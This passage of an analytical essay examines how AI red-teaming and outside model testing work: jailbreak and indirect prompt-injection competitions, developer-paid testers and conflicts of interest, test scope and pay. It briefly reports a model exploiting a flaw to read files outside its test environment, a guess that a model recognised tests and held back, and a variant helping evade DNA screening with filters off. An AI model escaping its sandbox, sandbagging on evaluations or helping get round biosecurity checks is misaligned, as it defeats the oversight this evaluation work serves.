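A successful attack in a competition proves that someone can break a system, but not how often a real attacker would, because entrants have advantages that criminals lack. In the indirect-injection competition, entrants could read the agent's conversation with its user before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. They could also watch the agent's response and try again. A criminal who plants text on a web page may not know what the agent is doing or what tools it has.

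Developers also hold back some defences during these tests. Anthropic left the filters unchanged during its demo so that everyone attacked the same system. In ordinary use, the company could investigate people who repeatedly set off the filters and fix weaknesses as it found them. A criminal would also have no grader to check whether a recipe was right, and could find out only by trying it.

The raw number of successful attacks depends heavily on effort. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. If the same crowd had continued for another three weeks, it would probably have broken each model many more times, even though the models would have been no weaker.

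Many breaks also repeat the same idea. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks with nearly identical wording, which together worked in 21 scenarios across nine models. Such repetition matters to a developer that trains on the results. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study of automated attack tools. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. At worst, new attacks hijacked the first copy in 47.5 per cent of tasks and the second in 27.5 per cent. The researchers think the larger collection was mostly rewordings. The test covered only 40 tasks and involved no human contestants, but a competition that rewards the number of breaks may encourage similar repetition.

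It is also unclear how much the size of the crowd matters. The top five entrants in the 2025 challenge each finished with 924 different breaks and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 44 behaviours times 21 models, they had probably broken almost everything available to them. A developer that had hired any one of the five might have learned most of what it could learn from the crowd about which defences fail. In the later competition, four people wrote all the attacks in the four groups that spread most widely across scenarios. Open contests may therefore be most useful for finding a few exceptional attackers, whom a firm can then hire.

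Automated attackers may further reduce the crowd's advantage. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios on a replica of the indirect-injection competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

Organisers accept much of this. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single message, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. They argue that low rates still matter because an agent may read thousands of outside documents a day. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 per cent, about five in a thousand attacks as good as the entrants' would succeed, and one success could be enough to empty an account.

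The better argument for open competitions is that they allow a fair comparison between models. Everyone works under the same rules, and the indirect-injection competition gave each entrant different code names for the models, so entrants could not share tips about which was weakest. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and those that drew more did not have clearly higher attack success rates. It is therefore hard to attribute Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 per cent, 17 times that of Claude Opus 4.5, to who happened to attack each model. The ranking may not apply exactly to the products people use, because the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fair.

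### What sponsors still control

The design of the indirect-injection competition was less independent than the attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and each had a model in the contest. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote the paper. CAISI contributed to the analysis and receives the data, so its favourable summary comes from a partner in the project. If the sponsors and organisers leave a dangerous behaviour off the list, entrants win nothing for finding it, however many of them take part.

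There are good reasons to involve developers in open competitions. They know which features they are about to release, and they can supply models that outsiders could not otherwise attack. Some subjects are also poorly suited to a public contest, which is why OpenAI's biology bounties require an NDA. But these arrangements restore much of the control that an open competition was supposed to remove.

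Anonymity keeps attackers fair during a contest, but it can also protect developers from embarrassing comparisons afterwards. For an unreleased model, it may also keep a launch secret. When Gray Swan published the results of the 2025 challenge, it withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at the developers' request. Readers can see that entrants broke "Model Orion" in 4.64 per cent of chats, but not who built it. The developers that sponsored the challenge still received the full set of attacks. After the later competition, each developer received only the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download.

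The organisers reply that outsiders are now involved in every stage. The UK institute ruled on the human appeals in 2025, and both it and CAISI receive the full data from the later competition, so two governments would know if a developer suppressed a result. Gray Swan also published the rates for the unnamed models. A private engagement would normally lack these checks, though they help the public only if the governments disclose what they know.

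In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model risks. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and follows a published conflict-of-interest policy. It contrasts these evaluations with its private testing for developers. The prize competitions fall between the two, since they are open to the public but developers help pay for them.

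## The case that the company under test should not choose and pay its testers

Gray Swan promises to pay for its public evaluations itself, and so accepts that readers care who pays. Critics of hired testing go further and argue that a developer's control over its testers weakens a result even when every tester is honest.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes this case for audits of algorithms such as hiring software. It counts anyone under contract to the company as internal oversight, even if that person works elsewhere. By that definition, hired red teams and all members of OpenAI's network are internal. The paper argues that if a company selects and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and has to do little afterwards, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", meaning the company's check on itself.

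Companies in other industries commonly pay their own auditors. Raji and colleagues surveyed ten kinds of third-party audit and found that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor in six of them, including checks on organic food and children's toys. In all six, an official body must accredit the auditor, but AI red-teamers don't have to be accredited.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises from before 2024, on systems that included GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. They suggest that a developer's own staff may never recommend blocking a release because they have a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it lack the power to block it. They conclude that offering red-teaming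 as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of precaution that reassures people more than it protects them.

Six publicised exercises cannot show what developers do in private, and a developer that fixes a problem may be right to release the model. But Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the fixes were adequate, because developers published so little about them.

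In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urged the industry to find ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit, and called for progress by the end of 2026. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from more demand for audits, though changing who pays could also cost some of them income.

In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge did not specify who would fund the evaluators or what they would see. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is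 money".

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks that removing developers' fees would not be enough to make evaluators independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators in an open letter. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman replied that the forum's own members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff who move between the two.

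### How a finding softens without a lie

Even in an honest engagement, findings can become milder at every stage, beginning with the choice of tester. Some firms grade problems more severely than others. A developer that keeps rehiring the firms whose reports seem reasonable to it may end up with lenient ones, even if no firm has changed its standards. Raji and colleagues cite research that found this pattern in vehicle inspections. Owners who could choose an inspector favoured lenient ones and were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car.

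Testers may also soften their judgements in the hope of more work. Brundage and colleagues argue that a rule against paying by result, like OpenAI's, is not enough, because an assessor may still believe the next contract depends on a favourable report. An evaluator that charges nothing has a similar worry if it needs the developer's permission to access the next model.

The forum's standard for its members' work, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard cannot stop evaluators' hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. He also says its employment check misses pending job offers. In his satirical example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary while he is still evaluating its model.

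Familiarity may have a similar effect, even when testers aren't thinking about reward. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier inspections that found inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

A narrow scope can produce a report that is accurate but misleadingly reassuring. Auditors who examined software from Pymetrics, which sells hiring tools, let the company help frame the questions and called this a "cooperative audit". Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let companies "meet commitments in form but not in substance".

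Late access limits how much testers can find. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely see a model more than a few weeks before launch, and often have only days to test it. Developers sometimes change the model during that time, which can invalidate earlier results. If testers find a serious problem two days before launch, everyone is under pressure to call it minor, because fixing it would delay the launch.

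The developer may then ask to review the report before publication. This can be reasonable, since testers make mistakes and a report may contain a working attack. But review also lets the developer argue over each severity rating with a tester who may want another contract. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct errors at set points and recording their objections, so that readers can see what the company disputed and how the auditor responded.

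Finally, the developer chooses what to quote. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope and handled all public communication of the results. It also made people sign an NDA to read the report. Even an accurate result can mislead if a company uses it to answer a different question. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the main legal complaint against Clearview, which concerned how it had obtained people's photographs.

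### The Gujarat experiment

Few studies have tested what happens when someone other than the audited company pays the auditor. The best direct evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Many hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send their report to the factory and the state regulator.

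Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

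For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different audit system in a two-year study of 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, entered the new system, while the rest continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks, and 35,000 to the least accurate.

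Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked plants in the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

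The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the programme.

Average pollution from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few plants with extreme readings heavily influence the estimate. Capping the highest values shrinks it to 0.14 or 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

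The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the new system changed several things at once. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that they had their own effect. Duflo and colleagues think each part of the system depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor might still invent the readings.

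### What carries over to AI testing

Red-team firms, like Gujarat's auditors, want their clients to hire them again. The experiment is also a reason for caution about some safeguards that reformers propose for AI, because Gujarat already had certified auditors and limits on how long they could stay with a client, and false reporting was still common.

The re-checks are much harder to copy in AI. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, and if the first reading was false, the two readings will usually differ. In AI testing, only a successful attack is easy to check, because the developer can run it again. Brundage and colleagues point out that a failed attack does not prove that the defences are strong, although an easy break-in does show that they are weak.

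The value of a clean result therefore depends heavily on who did the testing. Suppose a reader thinks a model has a serious jailbreak with probability q, and a red team would find it with probability d if it existed. After a clean report, the reader's probability should fall to q(1 − d)/(1 − qd). If q is 50 per cent, a clean report lowers it to about 9 per cent if the team would find the jailbreak nine times in ten, but only to about 44 per cent if the team would find it twice in ten. Both teams could truthfully write that they found nothing. The developer may have a good idea which kind it hired, but readers often do not.

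A second red team could still partly check the first one's work. One missed jailbreak might be bad luck, but if later teams kept finding serious problems in the same models a firm had tested, that firm would begin to look careless or lenient. These checks would require developers to keep each tested version available and to let someone else choose the second team.

Gujarat also had legal limits and a regulator that enforced them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants. A damaging red-team report usually has no such automatic consequence, so more honest testing might not lead to safer models.

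Random assignment is also harder in AI, where few people may have the skills for a particular test. An auditor who can measure one textile plant's wastewater can probably measure another's, but a specialist in software attacks cannot replace a virologist. Raji and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with making auditors change clients regularly. An auditor who stays longer learns more about the company but may also become more lenient, and they report mixed evidence on whether rotation helps. Assigning testers at random within each speciality would avoid the worst mismatches, but some specialities may have too few qualified people for random selection to make much difference.

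### Credit ratings

Credit ratings resemble red-team reports more closely than pollution readings do. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, and nobody can check that judgement at the time. The borrower often pays for the rating.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest commercial interests influence credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations (investments built from bundles of debt). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later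 downgrades.

Despite these findings, issuer-paid ratings may still be useful. A difference between two agencies' ratings does not by itself show which agency was right, and Strobl and Xia's result implies that any bias was smaller where less money was at stake. Commercial ties also do not always distort judgement. Raji and colleagues cite a study of independent experts who advise companies facing a takeover. It found that the chance to sell other services to those companies did not affect the quality of the experts' reports.

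Changing when the issuer pays may also help. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required payment upfront. That makes it harder for an issuer to withhold a fee because it dislikes a rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. Similarly, OpenAI's rule against paying by result doesn't stop it from hiring different testers next time.

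Red-team reports may also be harder to check against outcomes than credit ratings. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers can compare an agency's ratings with what happened. They can check a clean red-team report this way only if someone later breaks the model and says how.

### Why a developer might want harsh testers

Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that developers have good reason to pay for harsh testing. A jailbreak that becomes public after launch can embarrass a company, drive away customers and bring in regulators. The company suffers less if a contractor finds the problem first. Companies already pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and Brundage and colleagues note that these testers can find serious flaws that even highly qualified in-house teams have missed. The testers use aggressive methods but still work closely with the client on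 repairs.

The reply is strong for private reports because the developer who pays for them also reads them. A Gujarat plant needed a report to show the regulator and gained nothing from accurate bad news. A developer that wants to repair its safeguards needs to know where they fail, so a lenient report would waste its money. Reputation then favours thorough testers, because a firm that misses an obvious jailbreak may lose clients once someone else finds it, and a firm with a record of finding difficult flaws can charge more.

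Even Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. They also cite an older warning that treating a red-team exercise as an audit can make people share less about possible vulnerabilities. Engineers may speak more freely about weak points if they don't expect their comments to appear in a public verdict.

A developer's interests do not always match the public's. It bears only part of the harm if its model helps someone commit a crime, and it may care more about a launch date than about a failure that will probably never make the news. Managers may also not want written evidence that they knew of a problem. A company can therefore want tough testing for flaws that would embarrass it but care less about testing for harms that fall mainly on other people.

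The reply is much weaker for published claims, because the people relying on the result did not hire the tester. A customer reads a system card to find out whether the model is safe enough to use, but the developer would like the customer to think that it is. A mild report therefore has commercial value, as it did in Gujarat, and a testing firm could win work by being known among developers as lenient, even if the public would prefer a strict one.

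Readers can punish lenient testers only if they know who the testers are and can compare their past reports with later failures. The public therefore can't punish OpenAI's unnamed testers of GPT-6 Astra for leniency.

In a single engagement, testers often write a frank report for the developer's engineers, and the developer then uses part of it to support a claim in its system card.

A developer could keep hiring its own testers for private work while someone else chose and paid the people who checked its public claims. Brundage and colleagues would require something similar for more demanding audits. At the third of their four levels of assurance, funding must come from a source other than the audited company, but they do not think audits at that level are feasible yet.

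## Who decides what is tested

Even a tester with independent funding could miss a serious flaw if the developer decides where to look. The scope of a test determines which version of the model testers get, which safeguards stay on, which harms they look for, and which tools and how many accounts they may use. It also sets the time allowed, the definition of success, and whether testers may follow up something they weren't asked about.

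### Which model the testers get

Companies that make DNA to order check their orders for dangerous sequences. One of the tests run by the nonprofit SecureBio measures whether an AI agent will help someone get past those checks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes running this test on several variants of a model that OpenAI released in November 2026. The variants had different safeguards but the same underlying model.

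GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request when all its production safeguards were on. An early variant with the biological filters off refused only 2.1 per cent, although earlier pre-release models had refused every request under the same condition. In some cases the variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that the same help could still work with a dangerous sequence.

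After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. If SecureBio had received only the production version, it would have recorded a perfect score without learning that the score depended almost entirely on the filters. The filters provide no protection when a developer switches them off for trusted users.

Two products can also share one model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of an Anthropic system card, explains that Fable is the same model as Mythos with filters added. Fable's resistance to attacks in testing therefore doesn't show that Mythos would resist them.

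The settings used in a test also matter, because many models can reason briefly or at length before they answer. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Both choices are sensible, but the safety scores may not apply to someone who uses the highest setting.

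Even adding an instruction to a test can change how two models compare. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and many opportunities to do damage, such as making an unauthorised payment. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol caused such damage in 18.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 3.4 per cent. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rates fell to 8.0 and 3.0 per cent. The policy therefore reduced Sol's rate from about 5.5 times Astra's to about 2.7 times.

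### Harms, time and accounts

The choice of harms to test can affect how capable a model appears. One of Irregular's test suites for Astra covered three hacking skills. Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent in both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but 52 per cent in evading detection. Without the evasion challenges, its overall average would have been 100 per cent. The difficulty of the targets also matters. Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

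Some attacks take a long time to succeed. OpenAI's own experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser. They gave it the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. They later found that their copy lacked some of the released browser's protections. They then asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

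The number of accounts matters because some defences respond to a user's history. OpenAI refuses more kinds of hacking requests from accounts it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity. A tester who makes hundreds of attempts from one account may therefore face stricter defences than a criminal who spreads them across fifty new accounts. But if the developer exempts testers from bans, the test may make attacks look easier than they are.

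### Permission to follow a lead

Testers sometimes discover that a problem is serious only by going beyond their first finding. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, a US government body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent but at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. If the scope had covered only conventional software flaws, CAISI might have stopped at its first conclusion.

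Open-ended instructions can also uncover problems that nobody could have listed in advance. Dragos, an industrial security firm, worked with OpenAI to test protections for OpenAI's hacking models, using versions that refuse fewer requests. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), Rob T. Lee of Dragos describes putting a model on a mock power plant network and telling it "almost nothing". The model found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data for the plant's protective equipment.

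### One model, two verdicts

In an invented example, a red team writes ten prompts, each meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and tries each one with ten forbidden questions. Three of the 100 attempts succeed, two with one prompt and one with another.

The developer could truthfully report that the model passed or that it failed, depending on how a successful attack is defined. The model passes if one prompt must unlock all ten questions, since the best prompt unlocked only two, but it fails if any forbidden answer within 100 attempts counts.

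The second definition becomes harder to pass as the number of attempts grows. Under the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, a success rate p of 3 per cent per attempt gives about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success over ten attempts and 95 per cent over 100. If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent over 1,000 attempts.

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chance of success on another. Jailbreak attempts often aren't independent, because a prompt that works on one question may work on many. Suppose each of the ten prompts has a 3 per cent chance of working on every question and otherwise works on none. The average success rate is still 3 per cent, but the red team now has ten independent chances instead of 100, so its chance of getting at least one answer falls from 95 to 26 per cent. Its chance of finding a universal jailbreak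 is also 26 per cent, compared with practically zero if all the attempts were independent.

The formula can also be misleading when some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attackers have a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt on one task in ten and no chance on the rest. The average is 1 per cent per attempt, for which the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true chance for a task picked at random is about 10 per cent, because attacks on the other nine in ten never succeed.

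p can also change during a test. It may rise as attackers learn from failures, or because the model starts to comply after a long conversation. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure. Account bans lower p if they stop an attacker early.

OpenAI has used two definitions of success. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests of Astra, the model passes a set of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The GPT-5.5 biology bounty reserved its main prize for a universal jailbreak. The first definition suits testing how a model holds up against a persistent attacker, and the second suits finding the most useful jailbreaks. A model can do badly on the first and still have no known universal jailbreak.

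### What recent system cards disclose

The table covers outside tests of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including one from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). "Not stated" means that the detail is missing from the card's main passage on the test. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, so the detail may appear elsewhere in it.

| Model and date of card | Outside tester | What was tested | Version | Time | Main finding | Tester's own report |
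|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio, a nonprofit | Biological abilities and refusals | Several, from no biological safeguards to full production safeguards | October 26 to November 13 | An early variant without filters refused 2.1% of requests to evade DNA screening; its replacement refused all | Public |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Irregular, a firm | Hacking ability | Not stated | Not stated | Solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, but none of the seven hardest | Public |
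| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan, a firm | Indirect prompt injection | Safeguards on | Not stated | 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | None cited |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Unnamed partner | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The model exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment | None cited |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Gray Swan supplied the benchmark | Prompt injection | Not stated | Not stated | Best result yet on the benchmark | None cited |

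In its passages on Irregular and Gray Swan, OpenAI doesn't say whether it paid them. The table also leaves out the four unnamed organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards.

Gray Swan has also tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its own expense, for its public tracker. Attackers compromised the model 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica. That is lower than Astra's 8.5 per cent, but the figures are comparable only if Gray Swan used the same attacks and settings for both models.

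Test results for the same model can differ depending on who runs the tests. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside organisation Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found gains in some areas and losses in others. On hacking, Irregular's results showed no improvement, while the UK AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier.

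The blogger guesses that the model recognised some of the biological tests and held back, but the testers may have measured different skills. Either way, a developer could have reported no gain in hacking ability if it had hired only Irregular, or a large gain in biology if it had hired only Sequitur Research.

### Why developers keep scopes narrow

Developers have practical reasons to limit a test. Campaigns are expensive, though running the model is often a small part of the cost. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a typical run cost about $168 in computing charges, against a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute had spent five months building.

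Testers also have little time before launch. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and it received the updated variants only a week before the deadline. OpenAI released the model four days after the report. Testing more harms would have left SecureBio less time for each or required OpenAI to delay the launch.

Hazardous material also limits who can test a model without biological safeguards, and hacking tests could damage real systems. Irregular says it tested Astra in isolated environments without access to the public internet. The isolation protects outsiders, but it also prevents the tests from showing everything the model would do with a live connection.

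Critics can accept these limits and still object to the developer choosing what to leave out. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi reviewed OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, called the tests "pretty thin" and doubted that they would catch new dangerous abilities. He wants every developer to run every test that any developer runs, which would also make models easier to compare.

Developers already run some of the same tests. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, which all appear in the Astra card too. Shared tests make it harder for a developer to omit an embarrassing subject, although it can still choose the version and settings. They would also cost more, and a common list could leave the same gaps in every developer's testing if nobody added to it.

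The launch date is a weaker excuse, because the developer sets it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. The company could also delay a launch when outside testers need another two weeks.

Basic facts about a test, such as the number of attempts and the version tested, give an attacker little help, so the need to protect hazardous material doesn't explain why a developer would leave them out. A developer has a better case for withholding a detailed list of what nobody tested, since attackers might start there, but it could share that list with a government institute.

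### Reading "no critical issues"

If a system card says "external testers found no critical issues", a reader needs to know what "critical" meant and who applied the label. When the outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 read files beyond its test environment, Anthropic itself rated the incident as low severity but still disclosed it. A developer that reported only critical issues could have left it out without writing anything false.

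Readers also need to know what the testers found before the developer made repairs. After OpenAI updated GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have been accurate to say that the model refused every request to evade DNA screening, but that would have hidden the earlier failure. SecureBio gives the dates and refusal rates for both variants, so readers can see that testing led to a repair. If a developer makes a change like this after the last test, readers should know whether anyone tested the new version.

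The number of attempts matters even when they all fail. If 100 independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 5,000 failures, the upper limit falls to about 0.06 per cent. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones the testers tried, so readers also need to know which harms the testing covered, which tools and accounts testers could use, and whether they could adapt their attacks.

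A developer could report most of this in two sentences without revealing a jailbreak, for example: "Two firms, named below, tried 5,000 times over three weeks to get the released model to help with toxins, with all filters on and no limit on accounts. They obtained 12 partial answers, which they judged too incomplete to follow."

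## How testers are paid and what the pay rewards

A report that 5,000 attacks failed is stronger evidence of a model's safety if the testers tried as hard on the last attack as on the first. Whether they did depends partly on how they were paid. A tester paid by the hour can spend a day on an idea that may lead nowhere without losing income, whereas one paid a fixed sum per attempt earns less by doing so.

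The table compares five forms of pay. One engagement can involve several of them, for instance when a firm charges a developer a fixed fee and pays its testers by the hour.

| Form of pay | What earns a tester more | Who bears the cost of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| By the hour | Working longer | The client |
| By the task | Finishing more tasks | The client, if a failed attack counts as a finished task |
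| Retainer (a regular fee for being available) | Keeping the client | The client |
| Prize | Beating other entrants, often by being faster | Entrants who win nothing |
| Bounty | Achieving one difficult result that the developer has specified | The tester |

### Pay for time

OpenAI seems to have paid most of GPT-4's outside testers by the hour. Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times and reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023) that most earned about $100 an hour. The experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, so at that rate they made between $1,000 and $4,000.

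In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, by contrast, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe the GPT-4 testing and similar partnerships as ways for companies to compensate experts in "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". Murgia's interviews are better evidence on GPT-4, because Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay and did not study what testers earned. But Murgia spoke to only some of the testers, and not all of those reported the same rate.

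Rates advertised in 2026 are mostly a little lower. In March, Mercor, which recruits contractors for AI developers, offered red-teamers $50 to $111 an hour in its listing *AI Security Analyst* (2026). Its July listing, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, offered $70 to $84 to people in Europe with at least five years' experience. Its August listing for safety experts who speak English and Swedish, *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026), offered $48 to $62.

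Biologists can earn somewhat more. Weekday AI's *Biosecurity Research Specialist (PhD)* (2026), a listing from May, offers $105 an hour, and Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* gives past rates of $70 to $105. Both jobs mainly involve judging scientific work, not attacking models, but the rates show what a biologist gives up by competing for a prize instead.

Hourly pay makes it easier to interpret a test that finds no problems, because the developer knows how many hours it paid for and can ask how the testers spent them. Testers paid by the hour also have no financial reason to hide failed attempts. Claru's *Prompt Attack Researcher* (2026), a listing for hourly work, describes unsuccessful attempts as "valuable negative evidence".

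Hourly pay can also cover the work that follows an attack. In *STAR* (2024), a study of red-teaming methods, participants spent 1,614 hours attacking models and 1,622 hours annotating the results. They earned at least the local living wage.

Hourly pay rewards repeating familiar attacks as much as finding a new one. Clients can respond by dropping testers who find little. Mercor warns its red-teamers that projects may end early depending on "needs and performance", so an hourly tester may still feel pressure to produce results.

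A retainer lasts longer than a one-off contract. It gives a firm a reason to learn the client's systems and keep skilled testers available for the next launch, but also a reason not to annoy the client. Firms and developers rarely publish such fees. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI paid Haize Labs for red-teaming, but doesn't give the amount or terms.

Standing lists such as OpenAI's Red Teaming Network pay members only for projects, with no retainer. Mercor keeps a similar pool of biologists and tells them that a suitable project may come within a week or take several months.

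### Pay by the task

Anthropic paid some testers by the task and others by the hour in an early red-teaming study. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations in which they tried to make a model behave badly. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

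The researchers found that people could finish at least two sets of five conversations in an hour. Two sets paid $15 to $19, at a time when California's minimum wage was $15. Someone who finished three sets would have earned $22.50 to $28.50, so working faster raised hourly pay. Because the fee was for completed conversations, workers had no direct financial reason to make an attack succeed.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), another Anthropic paper, gives some evidence of the effect. It describes a group of about 30 regular workers, roughly half from each platform. Those from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the group's weekly data comparing model answers. The paper attributes this to their choosing to do more work and to pay that "incentivized quicker conversations", but it does not separate the two effects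 or show that quick conversations were worse. Still, haste is a particular problem in red-teaming because some attacks work only after many turns of conversation.

Paying by the task produced many attacks cheaply. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks and put the cost of the crowdworkers at no less than $60,000, or $1.54 an attack. But about 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects their habits.

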